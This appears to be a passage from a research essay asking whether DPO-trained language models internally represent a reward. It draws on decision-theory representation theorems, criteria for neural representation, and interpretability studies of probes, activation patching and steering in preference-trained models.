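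Again, better scoring did not go with better writing. Of the four losses Yuan and colleagues tried, the only one that improved the policy's own answers produced the worst reward model. Removing the reference model reduced accuracy little or not at all when they built the reward model from Llama-3.1-Instruct, which had already undergone preference training. They tested only mathematics, and removing the reference model also hardly changed the Reasoning scores on RewardBench.

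*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* finds the step scores much less reliable when the task is to locate a mistake. Suppose a three-step solution is correct and training gives it a total reward of 3. Step scores of 1, 1 and 1 fit the label, but so do 5, −4 and 2, because both sets add up to 3. The identity would determine the step scores if we knew the reward of every possible continuation, but the training data label only a few. The step scores can therefore reflect formatting or other features that accompany success without causing it.

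The proposed remedy still uses the log-ratio but trains it at every point in a solution, not just on the total for the complete solution. At each point, training fits the average log-ratio per token to whether the final answer was correct. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in reasoning, a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 39.1 on F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. The log-ratio from DPO scored 27.8, and the one trained on whole solutions labeled correct or incorrect scored 25.4.

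The differences were smaller when the models chose among complete solutions, at 28.1% for the new version, 25.1% for DPO and 26.3% for the other. Reinforcement learning guided by the new version produced a policy that averaged 16.3, compared with 14.0 for DPO's log-ratio. Both rewards have the same form, so at least part of DPO's weakness in scoring steps comes from training that constrains only complete responses.

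## What would it take for a network to represent a reward?

Researchers calculated every implicit reward in these comparisons outside the network, using two models and existing text. A policy doesn't do this calculation when it writes. When it produces the first token of a 200-token response, the other 199 don't exist yet. The log-ratio could therefore measure the quality of answers very well even if nothing inside the network evaluates them.

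### Two programs with the same implicit reward

Two small programs could write A, B and C with the trained probabilities from the earlier example, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. One, the multiplier, stores the reference probabilities (0.10, 0.60 and 0.30) and a reward for each response (1.10, −0.18 and −0.41). Each time it runs, it combines these using the formula for the optimal policy and samples from the result. The other, the table, stores only the three final probabilities.

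Both programs have the same implicit rewards, and no number of samples would tell them apart, so we have to examine how they work internally. If we set the multiplier's stored reward for A to zero, the probability of A falls from 30% to 12.5%. We can also overwrite A's probability in the table, but the table doesn't store a separate reward for A.

The training loss doesn't distinguish the two programs either. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this point. It splits a network into a map from inputs to internal states and a map from those states to outputs. If two networks give the same outputs and only one has some internal property, the outputs don't determine whether a network has that property, and neither does a loss calculated from them. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through its output probabilities,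 so the same reasoning applies. The result depends on which class of networks is considered. If every network of a certain design needed an internal reward to produce certain outputs, those outputs would show that a network of that design had one. But DPO's derivation makes no assumption about the network's design that could create such a requirement.

### Utility functions and the agents they describe

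Decision theorists have long had a similar dispute over whether the probability and utility functions derived from an agent's preferences describe states of its mind or only summarize its choices. The functions come from a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences among options, including gambles, meet certain conditions, such as never running in a circle, then there is a probability function and a utility function for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function apart from its zero point and unit.

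Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the uniqueness depends on assuming expected utility. The same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the rule of choice changes too. For instance, we can replace each probability p with 9p + 1, and value an option by multiplying each belief by the utility at stake and then subtracting that utility. A bet that pays 10 with a probability of 0.3 is worth 3 under the usual rule and 3.7 × 10 − 10 = 27 under the new one. A sure payment of 4 is worth 4 and 36 respectively. Every value is nine times larger, so the choices never differ. Zynda concludes that an agent we can represent as having probabilities need not actually have them.

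Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, illustrate the point with a bank machine. We can represent the machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences among actions. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind.

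Meacham and Weisberg then pose a dilemma for anyone who infers mental states from the theorem. If the claim that agents maximize utility is empirical, it needs evidence beyond the theorem, and psychologists' findings about people count against it. People give in to temptations they know are bad for them, and leave a room to avoid a cockroach they know is harmless. If "utility" is instead defined as whatever the theorem assigns, then every agent the theorem covers maximizes utility automatically, and we learn nothing about psychology from the claim. Meacham and Weisberg think it doesn't help to say that agents act "as if" they maximized utility, because this only repeats that the agents' preferences meet the theorem's conditions.

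The claim that a DPO-trained language model is secretly a reward model also depends on what "reward" means. If it means the log-ratio, every policy has a reward by definition, whether or not it was trained with DPO. The algebra provides no evidence that the network has a reward in the sense of something it computes and uses.

Some economists would be content with the definition. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are merely ways of redescribing what people do. They attribute a strong form of it to Gul and Pesendorfer, who hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On that view, the multiplier and the table don't differ in any way that matters. Dietrich and List defend the opposing view, mentalism, on which beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons.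 They argue that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence, but their theories are about how ancient people lived. A science can also gain more evidence over time, as biology did with better microscopes.

This argument is compatible with Meacham and Weisberg's. A claim about an inner utility can be meaningful, as Dietrich and List maintain, even if the theorem does not support it. Behaviourism is also harder to defend for neural networks than for people, because researchers can record and change every internal state of a network they run on their own computers.

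### How far the comparison with DPO goes

In both cases, we assume a rule by which hidden quantities produce behaviour, then use it to infer those quantities from the behaviour. But several sets of hidden quantities fit the same behaviour. An agent who thinks rain is 30% likely makes the same choices as one who thinks it is 60% likely, if the second agent values everything half as much as the first when it rains and 1.75 times as much when it stays dry. Similarly, a change in a policy's reward can offset a change of reference model, leaving the policy's behaviour the same.

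*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, which recently developed Zynda's argument, treats two descriptions as notational variants if we can translate each independent part of one into a part of the other while preserving the structure. Zynda's 9p + 1 meets this standard, much as a change of units would. The beliefs of the agents who disagree about rain do not, because neither agent's beliefs are a translation of the other's. By this standard, expressing β and all the rewards in a different unit only changes the notation, but changing the reference model gives a rival account of what happens inside the network, even though the outputs are identical.

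The implicit reward differs from a utility function in ways that mostly weaken the case for DPO. A representation theorem has conditions that an agent can fail to meet, so learning that an agent can be represented as a utility maximizer is informative. Learning that a model has an implicit reward is not informative in this way, because any two ordinary language models with the same vocabulary have a log-ratio. Utility theory also works from the agent's choices alone, while the implicit reward requires a second model.

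DPO calculates the implicit reward throughout training and uses it to weight each update, so the reward has a causal role in producing the policy. A person's character isn't formed this way, since nobody calculates a utility function and adjusts the person to fit it. This difference supports the view that a DPO policy represents a reward. But the training program does the calculation and stops when training ends, so the policy may retain only the resulting tendencies.

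### Information, use and error

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for anything between a network's input and its output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this usage makes it trivial to claim that a network has representations. Harding (2023) sets a stricter standard in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about that property, the system uses this information to perform a task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

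To test for information about reward, researchers can record the network's internal states as it processes many responses, then train a probe (usually a small classifier) to predict from those states which responses judges prefer. The probe has to succeed on new prompts, and it should also succeed on pairs of equal length, because judges tend to prefer longer answers and a probe that detected only length could otherwise beat chance. To show that the information came from DPO, researchers would need to find that the same kind of probe does worse on the reference model.

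A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network's internal state. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on what the model could use, since the network may not use what the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers can change the internal state and see how the output changes. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), editing the state for "these" from plural to singular should make "apple" more likely than "apples". The paper also discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Editing the states from which a probe decodes the board position changed the network's output, which is evidence that the network uses those states.

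To test for a reward, the edit would lower the probe's score for a planned or half-written answer, and the policy should then become less likely to write or finish that answer. An edit of the same size in a random direction serves as a control, because damage to almost any part of a network can make its text worse.

Testing for error requires a standard of correctness. The implicit reward can be wrong about what judges like, but not about the policy, because researchers calculate it from the policy's own probabilities. The relevant errors occur when an internal state overrates a response, such as a confident but false answer. If the state is a reward representation, the policy should tend to write such answers, and moving the state toward the correct rating should make the policy write better ones. *Language Models as Models of Language* recommends this kind of test for grammatical features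 and treats improved performance after the correction as the evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether the error condition is needed. Yetman drops it, arguing that success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. For example, an accurate map reliably misleads a driver who reads it upside down, while a map that gets only the highways right serves a driver who stays on highways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for its own purposes. For reward, it seems worth keeping, at least as a test. A state that merely accompanies phrases the policy tends to produce doesn't rate answers and so can't overrate one, which distinguishes it from a state that represents quality.

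### What a reward has to do

A network could meet all three conditions for information about judges' preferences and still not have a reward that governs its own writing. Suppose a user asks which of two essays a panel would prefer. The network might accurately represent the panel's likely verdict and use it to answer, yet never use it when writing an essay itself. Harding's conditions are relative to a task, so to identify a reward that governs writing, the task has to be choosing what to write. A reward representation also has to partly describe how things are and partly specify a goal. Yetman, who prefers conditions that aren't tied to one task, considers only representations that describe and explicitly sets aside those that specify a goal.

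First, the state has to rank alternatives. Its ranking of several answers to one prompt should predict the judges' ranking, including on new subjects and new wordings. A state that tracked politeness would do well when answers differed in politeness and fail when they differed in arithmetic. *Standards for Belief Representations* sets similar conditions for beliefs. It adds coherence and uniformity to accuracy and use, and notes that the two added conditions have no counterpart for linguistic features in general. Reward is closer to belief in this respect. A state that put A above B, B above C and C above A could not serve as a reward, however well it predicted single comparisons.

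The ranking must also affect which response the network chooses. A state that forms only after the last token could help a grader, but it can't have influenced the response. Researchers would therefore have to edit the state while several answers are still possible. They should look for the pattern seen in the multiplier, where adding 1 to the stored reward for B multiplies the odds of B against each of the other responses by 2.7, raising its probability from 50% to 73%, and leaves the odds of A against C unchanged. An edit to a real network that raised B's probability but also reordered A and C would have changed something besides B's reward.

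A more demanding test is whether the network represents the reward separately from everything else that makes a response likely. Setting all three rewards in the multiplier to zero gives back the reference probabilities. Similarly, if researchers switched off the reward in a network that represented it separately, the network would return to something like its reference model. That result would be strong evidence that the formula for the optimal policy describes the network's mechanism. A network that failed the test might still represent a reward, because training may have merged the reward with what the network learned about ordinary text.

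### The token scores as a value function

The mechanistic reading has a defence that avoids the two most obvious gaps, the need for a finished response and the need for a second model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function", treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. A Q-function gives the total reward to expect from writing a certain token and continuing optimally afterwards. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is

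π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

This is the softmax that a language model already applies to its logits, so Rafailov and colleagues read the logits as values, much as *Generalist Reward Models* does. If Q is β times the logit, sampling from the model is the same as following the optimal policy. The network computes the logits at every step without the reference model, and they directly determine the next token. On this account, the model computes a measure of how good each continuation is and uses it to choose.

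The original DPO derivation treated a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss for token-by-token decisions and prove that the log-ratio at each token can represent any token-level reward, up to potential shaping. They then look for signs that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens. In one example, they took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position", and scored both versions with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The token rewards changed mainly at the two errors.

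They also tested a prediction about search. If the logits define a value function, searching for the response with the highest reward and future value amounts to searching for the policy's most probable response. Beam search approximates this by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Keeping five improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimization.

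### What the value-function reading establishes

The defence correctly locates a quantity inside the network that guides each choice, but that quantity isn't the reward. The Q-function satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

where s′ is the text after adding the token. If A, B and C are single tokens that end the response, V(s′) is zero and, with β = 1, their Q-values are −1.20, −0.69 and −1.61. These are simply the logarithms of the trained probabilities, so they rank B first although A has the highest reward. Recovering the reward still requires subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, which is what Rafailov and colleagues did to find the errors in the job summary.

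The identity is also as general as the one for whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is "always" the optimal Q-function for some reward, whatever its training, though they add that this reward may not be well behaved. The equivalence between the two kinds of search is equally general, so the gain from beam search is only suggestive. Running the same search on the model before DPO would help show how much of the gain depends on preference training.

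The probabilities also don't determine the values. Adding 5 to every logit at the third token leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With β = 1, it raises the value of the text before that token by 5, adds 5 to the third token's reward and subtracts 5 from the second's. Rafailov and colleagues point out that all these rewards are equivalent, which is enough for training. But this is a problem for a claim about mechanism, because a value function should indicate whether a half-written answer is going well, and the DPO loss would be the same if a different random number were added to all the logits at each token.

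*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies models that find paths through a graph. Its version of Q-learning trains the logits themselves to approximate the Q-function, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for any step between unconnected nodes. If a logit is too high by 5, training can correct the error. In DPO, by contrast, calling the logits values is an interpretation that we add afterwards. Rafailov and colleagues write that "DPO does not train a policy to maximize reward". DPO changes the reward, and the optimal policy changes with it.

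A better argument for the defence depends on how well the policy performs. Suppose the reference model starts half its answers to a question with "Yes" and half with "No". Answers that start with "No" always get a reward of 1. Those that start with "Yes" get 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, the optimal policy starts with "No" 62% of the time. To get such probabilities right on many unfamiliar questions, a network needs information about how each kind of answer is likely to turn out before it has written any.

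Memorized responses would not explain that ability well. Yetman makes a similar argument about Othello-GPT. When researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data, 99.98% of its moves were still legal in a test that included such games. But a policy can also get the first token right through a simpler habit, such as starting with "No" whenever a question has a certain form. To tell these apart, researchers could keep the form of the question but change a detail so that the "Yes" answers turn out well. A policy that estimates value should then shift toward "Yes", while the habit would still produce "No".

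Even if a policy passed, that would not show that its logits represent value in any interesting sense. Logits meet the conditions of use and guidance automatically, since every language model samples from them. The open question is what the earlier layers compute to produce them.

### A reward without a single number

A functionalist holds that something is a reward because of the role it plays, so a search for one neuron, or one direction in the network's internal states, could miss a reward spread over many parts. Yetman's account allows for collections of states. Dietrich and List defend the reality of mental states but reject the idea that economists should replace talk of them with descriptions of brain processes. The absence of a reward neuron would be weak evidence against a reward, just as the absence of a coffee neuron wouldn't show that a person doesn't want coffee.

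Suppose a policy has separate detectors for correctness, politeness and padding, each of which raises or lowers the logits directly, and no component computes their total. The policy might still behave as though it had a total, because the effects combine in the logits, where a large gain in correctness can outweigh a small loss of politeness. We could reasonably say that the network has a distributed reward if the relative weights of these qualities stayed about the same across prompts. If correctness counted for more than politeness in one setting and less in a similar one, for no reason that the judges would recognize, it would be more accurate to say that the network has several separate tendencies.

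Researchers could measure how the network weighs one quality against another by weakening the detector for one and finding how much they must strengthen the other to restore the original choice. They would then check whether the same amounts work on new prompts. This test is informative only when the qualities conflict, as when the policy must choose between a blunt correct answer and a courteous wrong one. If politeness affects only the greeting and correctness affects only the final figure, the policy never has to trade one for the other, and they share a scale only because the analyst adds up the log-ratios.

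But functionalism can make the claim too easy to establish. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. If playing the role of a reward only meant producing the right probabilities, the table would have a reward as much as the multiplier does. Functionalists can avoid this by including internal roles, such as how changing one component would affect the choice. The claim that a reward is distributed then needs as much experimental support as the claim that it is a single number. The experiments are also harder, because researchers must identify several components and predict their combined effect.

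## What do studies of the inside of preference-trained models find?

Researchers have run some of the experiments that would help answer this question, mostly for other reasons, such as explaining why safety training is easy to undo. They use probes, which predict some property of a text from the network's internal state, and two kinds of intervention. In activation patching, they copy part of the internal state from one model or run into another and measure how the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the internal state as the model runs, to change its output in a particular way.

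### DPO and toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO reduces toxicity in GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. They first trained a probe on the network's last layer to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones, with 94% accuracy. They then looked for the parts of the network that push its state in the direction the probe found.

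Each layer of GPT-2 medium has a block of 4,096 units. Each unit has a key vector, which determines when the unit switches on, and a value vector, which the unit then adds to the network's state. Some value vectors lined up closely with the toxicity probe and made insults and swear words more likely. When Lee and colleagues subtracted one of these vectors from the last layer's state, the average toxicity of the model's responses to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

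DPO reduced toxicity further, to 0.208, but it hardly changed any of the weights and left the toxic value vectors almost exactly as they were. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset, a fairly consistent shift in the network's state that kept it away from the region where the toxic units switch on. Lee and colleagues easily reversed the effect by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic units by ten, which made those units switch on more readily. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started.

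Lee and colleagues strengthened the toxic units and left DPO's offset in place. This returned only the toxicity to its old level. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly it predicts that text, stayed at 23.3, its value after DPO, instead of returning to the original 21.7. The intervention is therefore only a little like switching off a separately stored reward, which should turn a policy back into its reference model.

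The training data also limit what we can learn about rewards from this experiment. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic response in each pair with a method that pushes GPT-2's own internal state toward what the probe classifies as toxic. The labels therefore recorded a property that the network could already represent, so DPO could fit them without creating a new evaluation of responses.

### Small changes across the whole network

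Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the most toxic units to the average values those units had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these units' activations, this patch should have produced most of the drop in toxicity. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

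| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic units patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic units account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts in units throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all units moved the state away from toxicity, and the others moved it toward toxicity. These opposing shifts largely cancel, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

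Yang and colleagues sort the units that moved the state away from toxicity into four groups. The last column of the table shows the effect of patching all of these units. The patch reproduced most of DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two. A large effect is not very surprising, because the patch leaves out every unit that worked in the opposite direction. The result is good evidence that the change is widely distributed, but weaker evidence that the four groups are the right way to describe it.

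Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without any training, by shifting the activations of units according to whether their value vectors pointed toward or away from toxicity. With one setting, toxicity fell to 0.241 in Llama, matching DPO, and to 0.125 in Mistral, lower than with DPO. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text. The edit involves no comparisons between responses, so a model can acquire much of the behaviour that DPO produces without acquiring anything that scores its answers.

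### Could the offset be the reward?

A supporter of the mechanistic reading could argue that these results actually count in its favor. If DPO leaves the existing mechanisms in place and adds an offset, the network resembles the multiplier, the program that stores the reference probabilities and the rewards separately. The offset would then be the stored reward.

The mathematics of the last layer gives this idea some support. As in the examples of likelihood displacement, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its final state along the difference between the two words' vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026), which credits the result to Raina and others, points out that this direction is the same for every prompt. If all the training pairs contain the same two completions, DPO therefore pushes every state along one line, much as steering does. Ordinary preference data contain thousands of different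 responses, so they don't single out one direction.

Suppose nevertheless that DPO only added a fixed vector to the final state. This would change each word's logit by its own fixed amount. Say the reference model gives an insult a probability of 0.50 and two harmless words 0.30 and 0.20. If the vector lowers the insult's logit by 2 and doesn't change the other two, the probabilities become 0.12, 0.53 and 0.35. With β = 1, the implicit reward is −1.43 for the insult and 0.57 for each harmless word, a gap of exactly 2.

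A reward of this kind is a list of word scores. The network stores it and it affects what the network writes, so the supporter is right in a weak sense. But the gap is 2 whether the model is insulting the user or quoting a character in a novel, and a list of word scores can't distinguish a correct proof from one that uses the same words but contains a subtle error. The offset in a real model may be more sophisticated, because it builds up over many layers and later layers can respond to it differently depending on context. To show that the offset evaluates responses, researchers would need evidence that its effect depends on what a response means.

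### Reading preferences from a network's state

Other researchers have looked for information about preferences in general. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train four small models, the largest with 2 billion parameters. They trained each model once to prefer helpful and harmless replies and once to prefer toxic ones. They then wrote positive and negative versions of the same texts and trained a probe on the five layers that DPO had changed most. The probe told the two versions apart with at least 99.8% accuracy.

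That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because toxic and harmless versions of a text are easy to tell apart. The main results don't include a matching probe of the models before DPO, so they don't show that DPO created the information. Marks and colleagues also didn't test whether this information affected what the DPO models wrote.

Marks and colleagues did run a more demanding test on models they trained with PPO to write positive film reviews. The true reward was known exactly because it came from a list of word sentiment scores. The probe usually got the sign of a word's score right, but its ranking of the words barely matched the list. The rank correlation was between 0.02 and 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and it was statistically significant in only one of the three models. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, while its score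 on the list is 2.7. The researchers then switched off internal features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task, which had at most a small causal effect on reward. The average reward of the models' reviews fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third.

Comparing a DPO-trained model with its starting model shows more clearly what DPO adds. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with six methods. For each model, they fitted a probe to tell the chosen response from the rejected one, using the difference between the network's states at the end of the two responses.

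The probe already worked on the starting models, which had been instruction-tuned. DPO made the two kinds of response harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, but it didn't make those models worse at answering. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model grades out of ten, Llama's score rose from 6.33 to 6.45 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39. KTO, which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, made the responses easier to separate. PPO and SimPO left the separation about the same.

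We might expect the opposite if DPO worked by building an internal score of responses. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the DPO loss interferes with preference information from instruction tuning because it treats differences in log-probability as a classification signal. But this doesn't easily explain why SimPO, which also compares the log-probabilities of two fixed responses, doesn't have the same effect. The researchers also acknowledge that they ran no causal experiments. Their probe reads the network's state only at the end of a response, too late for that state to have guided the writing.

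### States that change what a model does

Two studies from 2026 also intervened on what they found. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for an estimate of success by training a probe to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer to a question would be correct. The probe could predict this from fewer than 1% of the units in a layer, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons, after brain cells that respond to the value of a stimulus. A second small group of units tracked whether each new paragraph had made success more or less likely.

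They then set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting the same number of random units to zero lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed by only three or four points, so the damage did not affect all tasks equally.

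The value-function reading of DPO requires a quantity like this, one that is available early and concerns how an answer is likely to turn out. But the Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the result doesn't show what DPO does. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary. Some of the units they selected may have unusually large activations, in which case removing them could do harm for unrelated reasons. Units can also be necessary for reasoning without serving as a value. If a model uses an estimate of success to choose its next step, lowering the estimate for one approach should make it try another, but setting the units to zero mostly made it fail. The study also doesn't establish where the neurons came from. They occupied similar positions in two models trained from the same base, which would make sense if the base model already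 had them, but that comparison didn't include the base model.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for an internal evaluation that guides choices, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which one the model chose. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, then trained a probe to predict it from the model's internal state after reading the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and they remained accurate on topics missing from the probe's training data.

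Scores along the probe's direction also changed when the model's preferences did. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones by default, but the order reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The order didn't reverse for a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes the text, which suggests that the direction reflects more than the content of the task.

In Gemma, the direction also controlled choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's state over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. Depending on which task got the addition, the model picked the first task about 1% or 99% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. This kind of steering didn't work in Qwen, although the utilities were even easier to decode there.

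For Gemma, at least, this comes close to what a reward representation requires. But the model is choosing between two tasks described in the prompt, which is different from choosing among the many answers it might write to one question. Gilg and colleagues also compare the utilities with the model's own choices, not with the judgments of the people who labelled its training data. They don't report results for the same probe on a model before preference training, so the direction could have come from imitating characters in ordinary text, who also have likes and dislikes.

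### Does any internal direction track the log-ratio?

None of these studies compares an internal state with the DPO log-ratio. Chaudhury (2025) comes closest in *Alignment is Localized*, which uses the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogues. One layer at a time, he copied the Instruct model's state into the base model and measured how much this widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

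This measurement is closely related to the implicit reward. Replacing the whole base model with the Instruct model would change the gap by exactly the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. Patching a single layer therefore tests how much of that difference the layer can produce by itself, although the layers' separate effects need not add up to the total. Chaudhury found the largest effects in the middle layers, and four components of a layer's activations reproduced nearly the whole effect.

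We can't credit this effect to DPO, because Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning. The average change in the gap was about 160, which is enormous on a logarithmic scale and may mean that the patch disrupted the base model in a way that hurt rejected responses more. In a regression, layer 8 stood out as the important one, but its coefficient was negative, so larger changes in that layer went with smaller gains. The regression used only how far each layer's state had moved, so it didn't test whether any direction has a value that rises and falls with the log-ratio.

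No published study seems to have tested directly whether such a direction exists in a DPO-trained policy. The experiment looks feasible. Researchers would train a policy from a known reference model, calculate the log-ratios of many responses, and fit a probe to predict them from the policy's internal state, with a probe on the reference model as a control. The fairest target would probably be each token's log-ratio, because a probe could predict the log-ratio of a whole response only if the network kept a running total as it wrote, which writing well doesn't require.

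### Preference training as a set of shifts in behaviour

A simpler hypothesis is that preference training mostly changes a model's style, word choice and readiness to refuse, without creating any internal score. Yang and colleagues review several findings that fit this hypothesis. One team found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. Another undid a model's safety training by removing just 3% of its parameters. In a third study, fine-tuning on artificial tasks added a thin "wrapper" to abilities that the model kept. The toxicity experiments also fit, since the toxic units survived DPO and a simple edit could imitate its effect. The hypothesis would also help explain Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards often fail to carry over to paraphrases.

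Some implicit rewards depend on more than style. In the experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, the log-ratio distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones on 99.3% of new graphs. A preference for certain words could not do that, but a fairly local habit could. An ordering of the vertices fails to be a cycle only if two neighbours in the ordering have no edge between them, or the last has no edge back to the first. A policy that had become slightly more likely to name a vertex connected to the previous one, and to end on a vertex connected to the first, would give correct routes a higher log-ratio without rating a whole route. This habit goes beyond style because it requires reading the graph, but it doesn't require judging the complete answer.

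The hypothesis also allows the network to make some evaluations. Gilg and colleagues cite work showing that language models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model could recognize harm before preference training, which would then only teach it to connect that recognition with refusing. The results of Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar for preferences in general, because the models could already distinguish better responses from worse ones. On this view, training changes how existing information affects the output. That seems to be the simplest explanation of the DPO studies so far, but most of them concern toxicity, where changing a few habits makes a large difference. They provide much less evidence about qualities such as the soundness of an argument.

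### Why a probe can't settle the question

Even if researchers found a direction that predicted judges' preferences almost perfectly, they would need more evidence to show that a preference-trained language model is really a reward model. The network might not use that direction when it generates text. A probe might also find the same direction in a model that was never trained on preference labels. Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people praise and criticize other text, so a model may represent what judges like in the same way that it represents what critics thought of a film.

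Experiments on other properties show that decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to a direction's effect on behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions that best separated true statements from false ones scored about 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering along them had little effect. In a Gemma model, the difference between the average states for true and false statements scored only 0.596, close to chance, but steering along it changed the model's behaviour.

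The Gemma result also shows that a direction can affect the output and still be nearly useless for classification, so a failed probe wouldn't refute the mechanistic reading. Most of these probes are linear, so they can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form or computes only at certain words. A lower score after DPO, like the one Sinha and colleagues measured, may mean the information is now in a form the probe can't detect. Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. Gilg and colleagues suggest that their method may not suit Qwen's design, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens, so Qwen may use its preferences in a way that adding one vector to one layer doesn't affect.
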